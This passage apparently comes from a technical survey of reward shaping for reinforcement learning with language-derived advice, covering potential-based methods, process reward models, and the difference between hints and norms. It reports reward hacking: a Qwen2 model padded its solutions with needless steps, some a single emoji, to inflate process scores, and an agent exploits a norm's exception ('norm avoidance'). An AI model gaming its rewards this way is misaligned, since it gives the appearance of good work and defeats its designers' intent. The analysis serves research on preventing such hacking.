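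Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues developed this idea in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) for exploration bonuses, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses often depend on everything the agent has done so far, so a designer cannot write them beforehand as potentials over states. The method needs only the reward values, so it applies equally to language-derived rewards.

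### Repayment with interest

Because of discounting, the program has to take back more than it paid. An advice reward F at step i adds γⁱF to the return, and a deduction of x at a later step j lowers the return by γʲx. The two cancel when

x = F / γ^(j − i).

In potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the program makes the whole deduction at the last step. If the steps run from 0 to N − 1, the agent receives the advice reward Fₜ unchanged at every step except the last, where it receives

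−Σ Fₙ / γ^(N − 1 − n), with n running from 0 to N − 2.

In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5 for entering B and γ = 0.9, the agent receives 0.5 at B and then 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44 at the goal. Its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.9, the same as without advice.

The deduction needed to cancel an advice reward is only slightly larger than the reward over two steps, but it grows exponentially with the delay. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling one unit of reward from the first step takes a deduction of 1/0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 22,900, at the last. The discounted sum is still correct, but the learner has to estimate values from deductions that may be thousands of times larger than any reward in the task.

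It helps to think of the advice as a loan. Let Φₜ be the agent's debt just before step t, meaning all the advice it has received and not yet repaid, with interest. If the agent receives Fₜ and repays Rₜ, its new debt is (Φₜ + Fₜ − Rₜ)/γ. Rearranged, this gives

Fₜ − Rₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ.

The net advice reward at each step is therefore an ordinary shaping reward whose potential is the advice reward still to be cancelled. This potential starts at zero and returns to zero at the end of the episode, as the rule for terminal potentials requires. When the agent chooses an action, shaping subtracts the current potential from every action's Q-value, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

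The first of this argument's two conditions is that the episode ends. Without a time limit, an agent that loops between A and B forever never reaches the last step, so it keeps the full 2.63.

The second condition is that the advice must be what Forbes and colleagues call future-agnostic, meaning that an advice reward may depend on anything up to and including the current action, but not on later ones. Otherwise a later action could change the debt the agent already has, and the debt would no longer lower every action's value by the same amount. A language model that scores each action as it happens meets this condition, but one that scores earlier steps after reading the transcript of a finished episode may not.

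As with LEARN, a learner that sees only the state may also confuse visits with different histories, which here means different debts.

### Repaying sooner

Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when the agent repays. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the reward from step i that the program takes back at step t, so the shaping reward becomes

Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ / γ^(t − i), with i running from 0 to t.

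The shares of each reward that the program subtracts must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program may not subtract any part of a reward before adding that reward. PBIM is the case in which the program does all the subtracting at the last step. At the other extreme, the program could add and subtract each reward in the same step, which is harmless but useless. Forbes and colleagues also prove that every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies is equivalent to some GRM reward.

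They tested schedules with a fixed delay of D steps, in which the last step settles whatever is still owed. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, the interest is only 10.6%. With D = 1, the potential of each new state is simply the latest advice reward divided by γ. A fixed delay also keeps the debt bounded, so it would work even in the endless corridor. (Their printed matching function has an off-by-one error, which leaves the reward from step N − D unpaid, but the formula they derive for the shaping reward is correct.)

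One test used a grid in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The base reward was 1 at the goal, and the advice was an exploration bonus of α divided by the number of visits to the current state. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, while a second visit to a state adds a bonus of 0.0125, so the bonus rewards delay. The table gives the results for this setting. "Centred" means that the program subtracted the running average of past bonuses from each bonus before the agent received it.

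| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | Did not converge | – |
| Bonus added directly | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the last step | Did not converge | – |
| Repaid at the last step, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
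| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Without centring, the bonuses are all positive, so repaying them late puts large penalties at the end of every episode, where the goal is. With repayment after one step, the new bonus and the repayment nearly cancel where neighbouring states have similar bonuses, which leaves a small penalty for staying where bonuses are high. A delay of ten steps avoided both problems here, but the best delay presumably depends on the task, and Forbes and colleagues have no rule for choosing it.

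They regard slow repayment as partly an advantage, because the agent takes longer to discover that the advice is worth nothing in the end. The same delay occurs when the advice is bad. In a second test, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 moves away, a task easy enough to learn without any bonus. After 5,000 episodes, only the agents with no bonus and those that repaid after one step consistently took the shortest route. The other converted bonuses also left the optimal policy unchanged, but some agents using them had not yet found it.

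### Correcting only the harmful advice

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that adds a correction to the agent's advice rewards only where they would otherwise change which actions are best.

In the corridor, finishing from B is worth 1 under the base reward, while stepping back first is worth 0.81. With a bonus of 0.1 for entering B, an agent that steps back, returns and finishes collects 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.90, which is still below 1, so no correction is needed. With a bonus of 0.5, it would collect 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.26, so the program has to penalize stepping back by slightly more than 0.26. An agent that goes straight to the goal still keeps its bonus and earns 1.4 in total.

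The total advice the agent keeps now depends on its actions, which no potential-based method allows. This does not contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because the correction uses information about the particular environment. In this example, the program needed the values 1 and 0.81.

Those values are unknown on a new task, so ADOPS takes them from a critic, a network that the agent trains to estimate future reward. If the critic is wrong about which action is best, the correction can favor the wrong action. Potential-based rewards avoid this risk, which is greatest early in a task with rare rewards, when the agent has seen no base reward and the critic has nothing to learn from.

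Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game that Goyal and colleagues used for LEARN, which has extremely rare rewards and long episodes. The earlier conversions did not beat the unconverted exploration bonus, while Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS enabled the agent to use the bonus more effectively. The earlier methods probably failed partly because they cancel the bonus later in the episode, and discounting makes the amount they must subtract grow with the delay. Cancelling the bonus could also be expected to hurt the agent simply because exploration is most of the task in this game, so the raw bonus is mostly good advice.

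### Scores for steps of reasoning

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to reason. The base reward is usually 1 if the final answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones in a long solution, so developers often add a process reward model, which scores each step of the written reasoning.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action adds the next step. Developers usually set γ to 1. The text only gets longer, so the model cannot return to an earlier state, but it can collect more reward by writing more steps.

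Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small version of Qwen2 on mathematics problems, adding the process scores to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to pad its solutions with needless steps, some of which were a single word or an emoji. The process scores for one padded solution totalled 146. The model was less accurate than one trained with only the reward for correct answers.

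Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can no longer add reward. Delta, written DELTA in later work, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, counting the last step's score as zero. The rewards from step k onwards then add up to step k's score, however many steps follow. Both methods made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

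DELTA stops the padding, but it can change the optimal policy. The score of step k remains in the return for choosing step k, so a plausible step towards a wrong answer can still have a higher return than an awkward step towards the right one. In Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan's terms, DELTA is look-ahead advice with Φ equal to minus the score, but without the correction that adds Φ back.

### Subtracting the average score

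*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026) adapts both GRM and ADOPS to this problem. Its version of GRM subtracts the response's average score from each step's score. For scores of +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3, so the rewards become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The adjusted rewards always add up to zero, so a response's total reward depends only on whether its answer is correct.

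The language-model version of ADOPS adjusts the process rewards after the response is complete and the program has checked whether the answer is correct. It raises the process total of every correct response to at least a reference level U*, the highest process total available from that point, and caps the total of every wrong response just below U* + 1. Since a correct answer earns an extra 1, correct responses always receive a higher total reward than wrong ones, although the formula guarantees only a tiny margin. This version needs no critic, because the program can compare finished responses directly.

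Forbes and colleagues checked both methods on a dataset that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created in *VersaPRM* to train process reward models. It contains 84,098 responses by Llama-3.1-8B to 5,750 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. Zeng and colleagues gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the correct answers and used it to locate the first mistake, if any, in each response. They labelled every step before the mistake +1 and the mistake itself −1, and discarded all later steps. From a small manual check, they estimate that about 75% of the responses have correct labels.

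Forbes and colleagues treated these labels as process rewards and calculated each response's total reward under four schemes. A correct response counts as a false negative if its total is below the highest for the same question, and a wrong response counts as a false positive if it reaches that highest total. The table gives both as percentages of all responses.

| Reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total (false negative) | Wrong, highest total (false positive) | Wrong, lower total |
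|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| DELTA | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

The false negatives (44.8%) are less worrying than the false positives, because a correct response can be a false negative when another correct response has a higher total. For example, if two correct responses have five and eight good steps, their totals are 6 and 9, and the shorter one counts as a false negative. Favouring the longer response still changes the optimal policy, but it does not make the model give wrong answers. Under the original reward, 10.6% of responses have the highest total for their question, and about 30% of those (3.2% of all responses) are false positives, meaning that they are wrong.

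DELTA's 13.5% also needs careful interpretation, because many of these false positives are probably ties among wrong responses on questions where no sampled response was correct. Under DELTA, a response's total is normally its first label plus 1 for a correct answer, so a wrong response can reach the highest total mainly when none of the sampled responses is correct or when the correct ones have a bad first step.

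GRM's perfect results follow from its formula, which makes the scores in every response add up to zero. The total is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so random scores would have produced the same row in the table.

The main limitation of this analysis is that it re-scores stored responses without training a model, so it cannot show how a model would learn from the converted scores. It does show that the original scores create an incentive to write longer or wrong responses, and that the two conversions remove this incentive from the totals. The dataset may also understate the incentive, because the responses come from a model that was never trained on these scores, and because steps after a mistake were discarded and so could not earn any reward.

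### When the update does not use the total

Whether subtracting the average leaves the best responses unchanged during training depends on how the training algorithm uses the rewards. Forbes and colleagues state that their GRM formula preserves the optimal policy, but their three-page abstract doesn't include a proof, and it seems they haven't published a longer version. The following calculation is not theirs.

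Suppose the model has already written t steps. The converted rewards from this point to the end of the response add up to

t × (average score of the whole response) − (sum of the first t scores).

Only the first term can still change. The average depends on the steps still to come, so the model can raise it by writing steps that score well. After ten steps, raising the average by 0.1 is worth as much as a correct answer.

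For example, suppose the first four steps each scored +1, and the language model must choose the fifth and last. One option gives the correct answer in a way that the process reward model scores −1. The other gives a wrong answer that looks good, and scores +1.

| Last step | Average score | Converted score of last step | Reward for answer | Reward from last step onwards | Total for whole response |
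|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but disliked | 0.6 | −1.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals favour the correct answer, but an update that considers only the rewards from the last step onwards favours the wrong one.

Many algorithms ignore earlier rewards when they judge an action, which is normally harmless because an action cannot change rewards already received. Subtracting the average breaks this assumption, since the last score changes the amount deducted from all the earlier ones. In GRM's terms, the program takes back part of each reward before giving it, which the 2024 conditions forbid. Forbes and colleagues say they dropped one of those conditions to make the method more general. Without that condition, the result for the whole-response total still holds, but the debt argument for individual steps does not.

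Padding a solution with extra steps can also earn more reward than answering correctly. Suppose the first three steps scored +1, +1 and −1. From that point on, one more good step and a correct answer give 3 × 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 1.5, while seventeen more good steps and a wrong answer give 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7.

Two common training algorithms assign credit within a response differently. Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one question, compares their rewards with the group average, and gives every word of a response the same credit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a value model to spread the credit over individual words, so it judges each choice by what comes after it. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that developers typically combine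 process reward models with algorithms like PPO.

| The update credits a step with | What the scores contribute after subtracting the average |
|---|---|
| The total for the response | Nothing |
| The rewards from that step onwards | t × average − earlier scores |
| That step's own reward | Its score − average |

The first row is safe but makes the process reward model pointless. *VeriGate* (2026) describes GRPO's main weakness on hard problems as getting no learning signal from some groups of responses. If every response to a question is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Process scores could help here, but after subtracting the average, every total is still 0. Any potential that is zero at the end has the same drawback, since it shifts every total equally.

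A conversion can therefore help only if the algorithm gives different steps different credit, and the guarantee then has to hold from every step onwards. Cancelling the accumulated scores at the last step achieves this, so scores of +1, +1 and −1 become +1, +1 and −2. In the example with four good steps, the last step's converted score is −4 whichever answer the model gives, so the correct answer is ahead by 1. Forbes and colleagues recommend subtracting the average partly because it avoids deductions that grow very large, but with γ = 1 delaying a deduction doesn't increase it, so this problem doesn't arise whenever the deductions are made.

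### Potentials and fading weights in recent training methods

A developer can also use an estimate of eventual success as the potential, as with the progress estimates for robots. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, checks before and after a tool call whether the model would answer correctly. The potential is the correctness of this trial answer, and the process reward is the change in potential across the call. *TACO* proves policy invariance for γ = 1, provided the final potential is zero.

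That requirement matters even with a single tool call. If training adds only the difference across the call, the model gains a reward of 1 whenever its trial answer goes from wrong to right. A model that reasons badly at first and then recovers would receive more reward than one that was right all along. The other differences in the sum, including the final deduction, cancel this advantage.

Kim and Yun train models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step of a proof. They describe their rewards as an approximation to potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that the proof so far can be completed, and falls to zero after an error. They credit each step only with its own reward because crediting it with all later rewards made training unstable. With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised the share of a standard problem set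 that one model solved from 56.7% to 59.2%, but brought no improvement on a harder set. Because the shaping is approximate, it isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, although errors matter less here because the scores come from a proof checker rather than another model.

Other methods limit the influence of process scores without using potentials. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of the scores with their minimum, so a response is scored by its worst step and padding cannot raise its score. Training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum matched the performance of methods based on checked answers in 30% of the training steps. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) treats process scores as relative preferences, so that the reward for the final answer remains dominant. These designs make the scores harder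 to exploit, but the scores can still affect which response is best.

Fading process rewards to zero during training, as PIES does with its advice, removes them from the final objective. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that edits video by calling tools. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after the 30th update while the reward for the finished result fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th updates prevented most of this harm. The model then averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, against 0.559 for a model trained on results alone, so the process rewards had added little to the final performance.

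## When the instruction was meant as a norm

The conversions described so far remove the influence of language on the agent's final policy. That is appropriate for a hint, but a norm should change the final policy wherever the norm conflicts with the base reward. If a designer turns a norm into a potential, the norm no longer affects what the agent does once it has learned an optimal policy.

### The flowerbed

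Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a gate, with γ = 0.9. The shortest route takes four steps, the second of which lands in a flowerbed. A path around the bed takes six steps. The garden's owner tells the robot to take the path because she wants to keep her flowers.

A plain penalty of 0.5 for entering the bed applies on the second step, so it reduces the return by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the robot goes round. If the designer instead gives the bed a potential of −0.5 and every other place a potential of 0, stepping into the bed adds a reward of 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45, and stepping out adds 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. Discounted to the start, the robot loses 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 on entry and gains 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 on exit. These cancel, so the robot tramples the flowers.

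| Return | Base reward only | Penalty of 0.5 | Potential of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the flowerbed, 4 steps | 0.729 | 0.279 | 0.729 |
| Round by the path, 6 steps | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

A stronger potential makes no difference. At −50, the robot pays 40.5 and gets back 40.5.

Other methods that preserve the optimal policy fail in the same way. PIES fades the instruction out. Potential-based intrinsic motivation, which cancels all advice at the last step, would give the robot an extra reward of 0.5/0.81 = 0.62 at the gate to make up for the penalty. The original version of DPBA would enforce the norm, because once its potential has converged, the agent maximizes the base reward plus the advice. The advice can therefore change the optimal policy, which makes this version unsuitable for hints but suitable for norms, though a plain penalty has the same effect and is simpler.

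### "Be brief"

Language models offer a less artificial case. Zhang and colleagues' *Length Value Model* estimates how much text a model has left to write, and they describe two ways to use that estimate in training. A developer can add a length term to the task reward, which changes the objective, or use the estimate as a potential, which leaves it unchanged. They note that the potential rewards steps that bring the end closer but does not reward short responses as such.

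In their length term, every token costs 1 − γ, so a response of L tokens scores −(1 − γᴸ). With γ = 0.999, this is −0.10 for 100 tokens and −0.63 for 1,000. Suppose a correct answer of either length earns an undiscounted task reward of 1. If the developer adds half the length score, the totals are 0.95 and 0.68, so the model should prefer the short answer. If the length estimate serves as a potential, both answers receive the same shaping total, which depends only on the prompt. An instruction to be brief would therefore not bind the trained model. (A developer who discounts the task reward has already built some preference for short answers into the base reward, and the potential adds nothing to it.)

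Zhang and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained with a length penalty. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model averaged 6,595 tokens and answered 60% correctly, while the model trained with the penalty averaged 5,599 tokens and answered 51% correctly. Some of that difference may come from other aspects of the training, but the pattern fits a binding norm. At the optimum, a potential would not have reduced accuracy, but it could not have shortened the answers either.

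### When the base reward already contains the norm

Converting an instruction into a potential doesn't weaken the norm behind it if the designer has already put that norm into the base reward. If the base reward penalizes trampling, for example, "go round by the path" becomes a hint about how to earn more reward, and a potential can express that hint.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) divides the work this way. In Star Wars, a restraining bolt is a device that makes a droid obey. In the paper, it is a program that adds rewards for following a specification. In one example, a robot serves guests at a party. Its own reward covers only deliveries, so it learns to bring any item to anyone. The bolt adds the rule that each guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol.

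In the method of De Giacomo and colleagues, a person writes the rule as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small table of stages that records how much of the rule has been fulfilled. The robot sees the current stage as part of its state and receives an extra reward when a sequence of events satisfies the formula. This ordinary added reward encourages the robot to follow the rule. The method also uses a kind of reward shaping based on the stages, but only to give the robot some of the reward earlier so that it learns faster.

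### When obeying costs nothing

The argument assumes that the norm conflicts with the base reward, but sometimes it doesn't. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) describes a robot that must cross a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. There are 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The robot should comfort the crying ones and avoid walking over the others, but its base reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other move. The room has 48,620 shortest routes, each with 18 moves and the same total base reward. If some of them treat the babies well, the norm only has to make the robot choose one of those.

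A potential doesn't do even this, because all 48,620 routes remain optimal. A penalty of any size would break the tie. Wu and Lin add their reward directly. They compare the robot's policy with records of human behaviour, penalize actions that the robot favours and people almost never take, and reward actions that people usually take and the robot neglects. Their robot walked over fewer babies and comforted more than a robot without these rewards, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly. However, the "people" in the experiment were random walkers programmed to follow the rules 95% of the time, so it is unclear whether real records would show the norms as clearly.

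As with the two equal corridors, shaping may still tip the agent towards one of the routes. It may also influence behaviour before the agent has found an optimal policy. After one step into the flowerbed, the robot's estimate of the value of entering it drops, so the robot tends to avoid it for a while. If the robot finds the path during that time and stops exploring, it may use the path forever.

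But the robot complies only until it learns that crossing the bed is quicker. Each further exploratory step into the bed corrects its estimate, so longer training makes this discovery more likely. A designer who relied on the potential to enforce the norm would get less compliance as training improved.

The potential also can't protect the flowers during training, because the robot has to step on them to learn that doing so lowers its reward. A plain penalty has the same defect. If the training takes place in a real garden, the designer needs something that stops the robot before it steps on the flowers.

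### Instructions as evidence about the reward

The designer may also have forgotten to account for the flowers in the base reward. The base reward is then wrong, and the owner's sentence is evidence about the right one. A small calculation shows how much of that evidence a potential discards.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that trampling really costs 0.5. The expected return of the short route is then 0.729 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.639, which is better than 0.590, so the robot should cross. Now the owner says "go round by the path". Suppose she would say this with a probability of 0.8 if she cared about the flowers, and 0.1 if she did not (perhaps because the bed is muddy and she thinks the path is faster). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the flowers matter becomes

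0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67.

The expected return of the short route falls to 0.43, so the robot should go round. The optimal route changes at a probability of 0.31. If the designer turns the sentence into a potential, the robot crosses regardless of the probability.

Inferring the objective this way lets the robot respond to the reasons behind an instruction, but it requires a model of the speaker, and two plausible models of the same person can lead to opposite actions from the same words. If the owner recommends the path to everyone, and would say so half the time even if she did not care about the flowers, the probability rises only to 0.29 and the robot should still cross.

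Inverse reinforcement learning, a better-known relative of this approach, infers the reward from what people do. Wu and Lin object that it needs costly records of people pursuing the same goal, and that those people may not pursue it well. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, add that demonstrations may fail to show how important it is not to do something. A film of people walking round the flowerbed doesn't show whether they avoided the shortcut or never noticed it, whereas a sentence can state the prohibition outright.

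### What a penalty has to outweigh

The most direct way to enforce a norm is to penalize breaking it. An agent will still break the norm if complying would lose it more reward than the penalty, so the designer has to choose the right size of penalty. In the garden, any penalty above 0.154 makes the robot take the six-step path. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot will take a detour of up to 13 steps in total, but it will trample if the detour is any longer. A penalty above 0.81 outweighs the value of the delivery, so the robot will take a detour of any length, and if there is no other way to the gate, it won't go at all.

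Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, regards this kind of trade-off as a mistake in principle. He criticizes one of his earlier frameworks for turning moral judgements into numbers that the agent could balance against its task. He argues that this may be acceptable for ethical compromises, but that a norm is an obligation and should bind the agent regardless of what it would gain by ignoring it.

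Rewarding obedience instead of punishing disobedience can also go wrong. De Giacomo and colleagues say that designing a restraining bolt requires knowing only the rough size of the agent's other rewards. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives a case in which no size of reward for obedience works. A merchant collects goods and carries them to market, earning 50 for each item collected and 100 for each item delivered. A norm forbids taking wood from trees. The bolt gives the merchant a reward of r at every step on which it has not broken the norm, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

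The merchant passes one rock, from which it may take ore, and one tree. Taking the wood would earn it 50 immediately and 100 six steps later, so the reward for obeying must satisfy

r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.1.

But the merchant can also linger in a dangerous area for 15 steps, failing to escape from bandits. It breaks no norm there, so it collects r at each step, while a merchant that goes straight to market collects r only ten times. The lingering merchant loses its goods and receives a final penalty of 50. Going to market is worth more than lingering only if r is below 60.0. Since r must also be above 103.1, no value of r works.

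Neufeld and colleagues saw this behaviour in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles. As with the looping in the corridor, the agent collects more reward by staying in the episode longer. They solve this by only punishing violations. The penalty for taking wood must still exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit because staying longer no longer earns extra reward.

Multiplying the rewards causes a different problem. Al Nahian and colleagues score actions with a classifier trained on Goofus and Gallant, an American comic strip about one boy who always behaves badly and another who always behaves well. In two of their designs, the agent's reward is its task reward times a score for how acceptable the action is. In a game where a superhero must stop a bank robbery, violence is the shorter way to succeed. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned to use violence, while the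 agents trained on the multiplied rewards almost always chose the peaceful way.

In another game, a post office clerk earns rewards for stamping forms and misses some of them whenever it helps someone. The same two designs produced almost no helping in this game. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the extra reward was too small to make up for the loss. A simpler explanation may be that the formula multiplies the task reward by a score, and helping earns no task reward, so the result is zero whatever the score.

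### Limits and priorities

A designer who doesn't want to guess a penalty can set a limit on violations and let the training algorithm find the penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, each limit has a multiplier, a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the limit. For the flowerbed, the multiplier would rise until it passed 0.154 and the path became the better route. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (*Direct Behavior Specification*, 2021) warns that when the agent takes a long time to discover how to comply, the multiplier may grow very large and make learning unstable. The paper therefore rescales the weights of the task and the limits so that they always add up to 1.

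Another approach keeps the norm and the task as separate objectives. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains that two policies are incomparable when each is better on a different objective. The two routes through the garden are incomparable until someone ranks the flowers against the delivery time. If the flowers always come first, the agent keeps only the policies with the fewest violations and chooses the fastest of those. Under this lexicographic ordering, the size of the penalty and the length of the detour no longer affect whether the agent avoids the flowers.

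In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) obtain such an ordering from ordinary penalties. Their algorithm calculates how large each penalty must be for the more important norms to take priority. They prove that the resulting policies minimize violations in order of priority, with later violations counting for less because of discounting. A designer can also drop a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent.

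The ranking of norms still has to be specified. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of test environments, assigns each norm a number for its force and ranks the norms by that number. In one scenario, the agent can either avoid personally harming someone or minimize total harm, and swapping the two norms' numbers reverses their priority.

Norms also have structure that a list of limits does not capture. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) point out that a norm describes ideal behaviour, so an agent can break it, another norm can override it, and breaking it may create a new duty. The owner might say, "Keep off the flowerbed, but if you have to cross it, walk between the plants." *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) shows that penalties handle this simple case well, because with any positive weights, breaking both rules brings a larger penalty than breaking only the first.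 Once several norms interact, though, someone has to choose the weights to fit the intended priorities.

Giving norms strict priority encourages a new kind of evasion, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Many norms have exceptions, and an agent may be able to trigger one. Suppose the owner allows anyone carrying a watering can to enter the bed. A robot could pick up a can on its way, take the shortcut, and ruin the flowers without breaking a rule. Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking and finds that an earlier design of Neufeld's, which gives norms priority over the task, is prone to it. He argues that writing norms more carefully is not enough, because conceptual mistakes have often escaped notice in the history of computing.

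### Filters on actions

A designer can also leave the reward alone and restrict what the agent may do. A filter that removes every move into the flowerbed keeps the robot on the path from the start of training, and the robot learns the fastest permitted route. Of the alternatives here, only a filter protects the flowers during training.

The drawback is that the filter must recognize a violation before it happens and leave the agent something to do when every available action breaks a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) address that situation by combining a learning agent with deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligations and permissions. But this kind of reasoning can be slow. The 2024 paper on restraining bolts criticizes a related method for running a theorem prover at each new state during training, and for neglecting norms that extend over time.

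Softer filters change the probabilities of actions without forbidding any. PIES would be such a filter if its bias never faded. Al Nahian and colleagues tried a version in which the agent trains on the task reward alone, and the classifier's rating of each action multiplies the score that the agent's network gives it. In the post office, this was the only design that led to much helping, and the agent earned about 40% of the highest task score. As printed, the formula can make the agent more likely to take an action that the classifier rates negatively, because the network's score for that action can also be negative, and the product is then positive.

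The strength of a soft filter is easy to adjust after training. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reports that violations in a set of games fell as the filter's weight rose, and were lowest at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues used their length estimates in a similar way, to favour words that lead to shorter answers. At about 5,600 tokens, the original model with this filter answered 54% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 51% for the model trained with a length penalty. The difference is small, but it suggests that a developer can make a model brief without retraining it.

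### Protection against bad advice

All these alternatives let language change the agent's final behaviour, so errors in the language-derived signal can change it too. The classifier of Al Nahian and colleagues gave "annoy teammates" an average confidence of 0.345 for acceptable and 0.218 for unacceptable, nearly the same as "help teammates" (0.363 and 0.200). It rated "go north" as unacceptable on balance (0.274 and 0.310). The wording of the descriptions also mattered. Different online workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and with one set of descriptions the superhero agent used a mixture of peaceful and violent actions.

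An agent that receives such scores as added reward may learn to annoy its teammates and avoid going north, and more training will only make it better at this. If the scores were used as a potential instead, the same errors would slow the agent's learning but leave the optimal policy unchanged.

The same goes for lies. Suppose a rival puts up a sign telling robots to keep off the path, and a language model that reads the sign lowers its rating of the path. The rival has changed the robot's objective if this rating is used as a penalty, but can only delay the robot if it is used as a potential.

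This is a good reason to use potentials for text from unknown sources, or for scores from a model that nobody has checked. But potentials are still unsuitable for norms, because policy invariance prevents the owner's wish from changing the optimal policy, just as it does the rival's lie. To protect the agent from the lie and keep it bound by the wish, someone has to separate the two before either is converted into a number.

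### Who decides

The wording of an instruction often doesn't show whether it is a hint or a norm. "Go round by the path" may mean that the shortcut is muddy and the path is faster, or that the owner wants to keep her flowers. The difference is whether the speaker would still want the instruction followed if it made the task harder. If the robot found the ground dry and took the shortcut because it was quicker, a speaker who had meant a hint would be pleased, but one who had meant a norm would be annoyed.

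Designers often treat an instruction as a hint without considering whether it was meant as a norm. In their paper on LEARN, Goyal and colleagues define an instruction as a command that describes the intended behaviour. But their agents earn the base reward for reaching a position by any route, and the instruction affects the reward only through a potential, so "Jump over the skull while going to the left" is only a hint. That is surely right for a video game, where nobody minds how the character gets there. But a household robot with the same reward formula would also treat "go round the rug while going to the left" as a hint, even if its owner meant it as a requirement.

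With a restraining bolt, a separate authority decides what counts as a norm by writing it into the bolt, and everything else is up to the agent's designer. The authority has its own sensors and need not know how the agent represents the world. This division is clear, but it works only for rules that someone has written down formally. Alcaraz builds on a design that consults several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each may offer arguments for or against applying a norm in the current situation, and a reasoning program weighs them. This allows for disagreement, but someone has to collect everyone's arguments first.

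When nobody can ask the speaker, the designer has to compare the two possible errors. If the robot treats a hint as a norm, every delivery loses 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139. If it treats a norm as a hint, it tramples the owner's flowers. The penalty of 0.5 is discounted to 0.45, and the shorter route saves 0.139, so the net loss is 0.311. Treating the sentence as a norm is therefore better when the probability that it is one exceeds 0.31. The second error is also harder to notice, because a robot that tramples the flowers gets the highest possible base reward, so nothing in its training record looks wrong.

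## What the conversion costs in practice

If a designer treats the language as a hint and converts it correctly, the agent may still learn more slowly than it would have without advice. The potential can penalize useful moves, and getting it from a language model may take a million calls.

### The penalty on slow progress

Suppose a language model scores a robot's progress at 0.800 and, one useful move later, at 0.805. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for that move is

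0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800 = −0.003.

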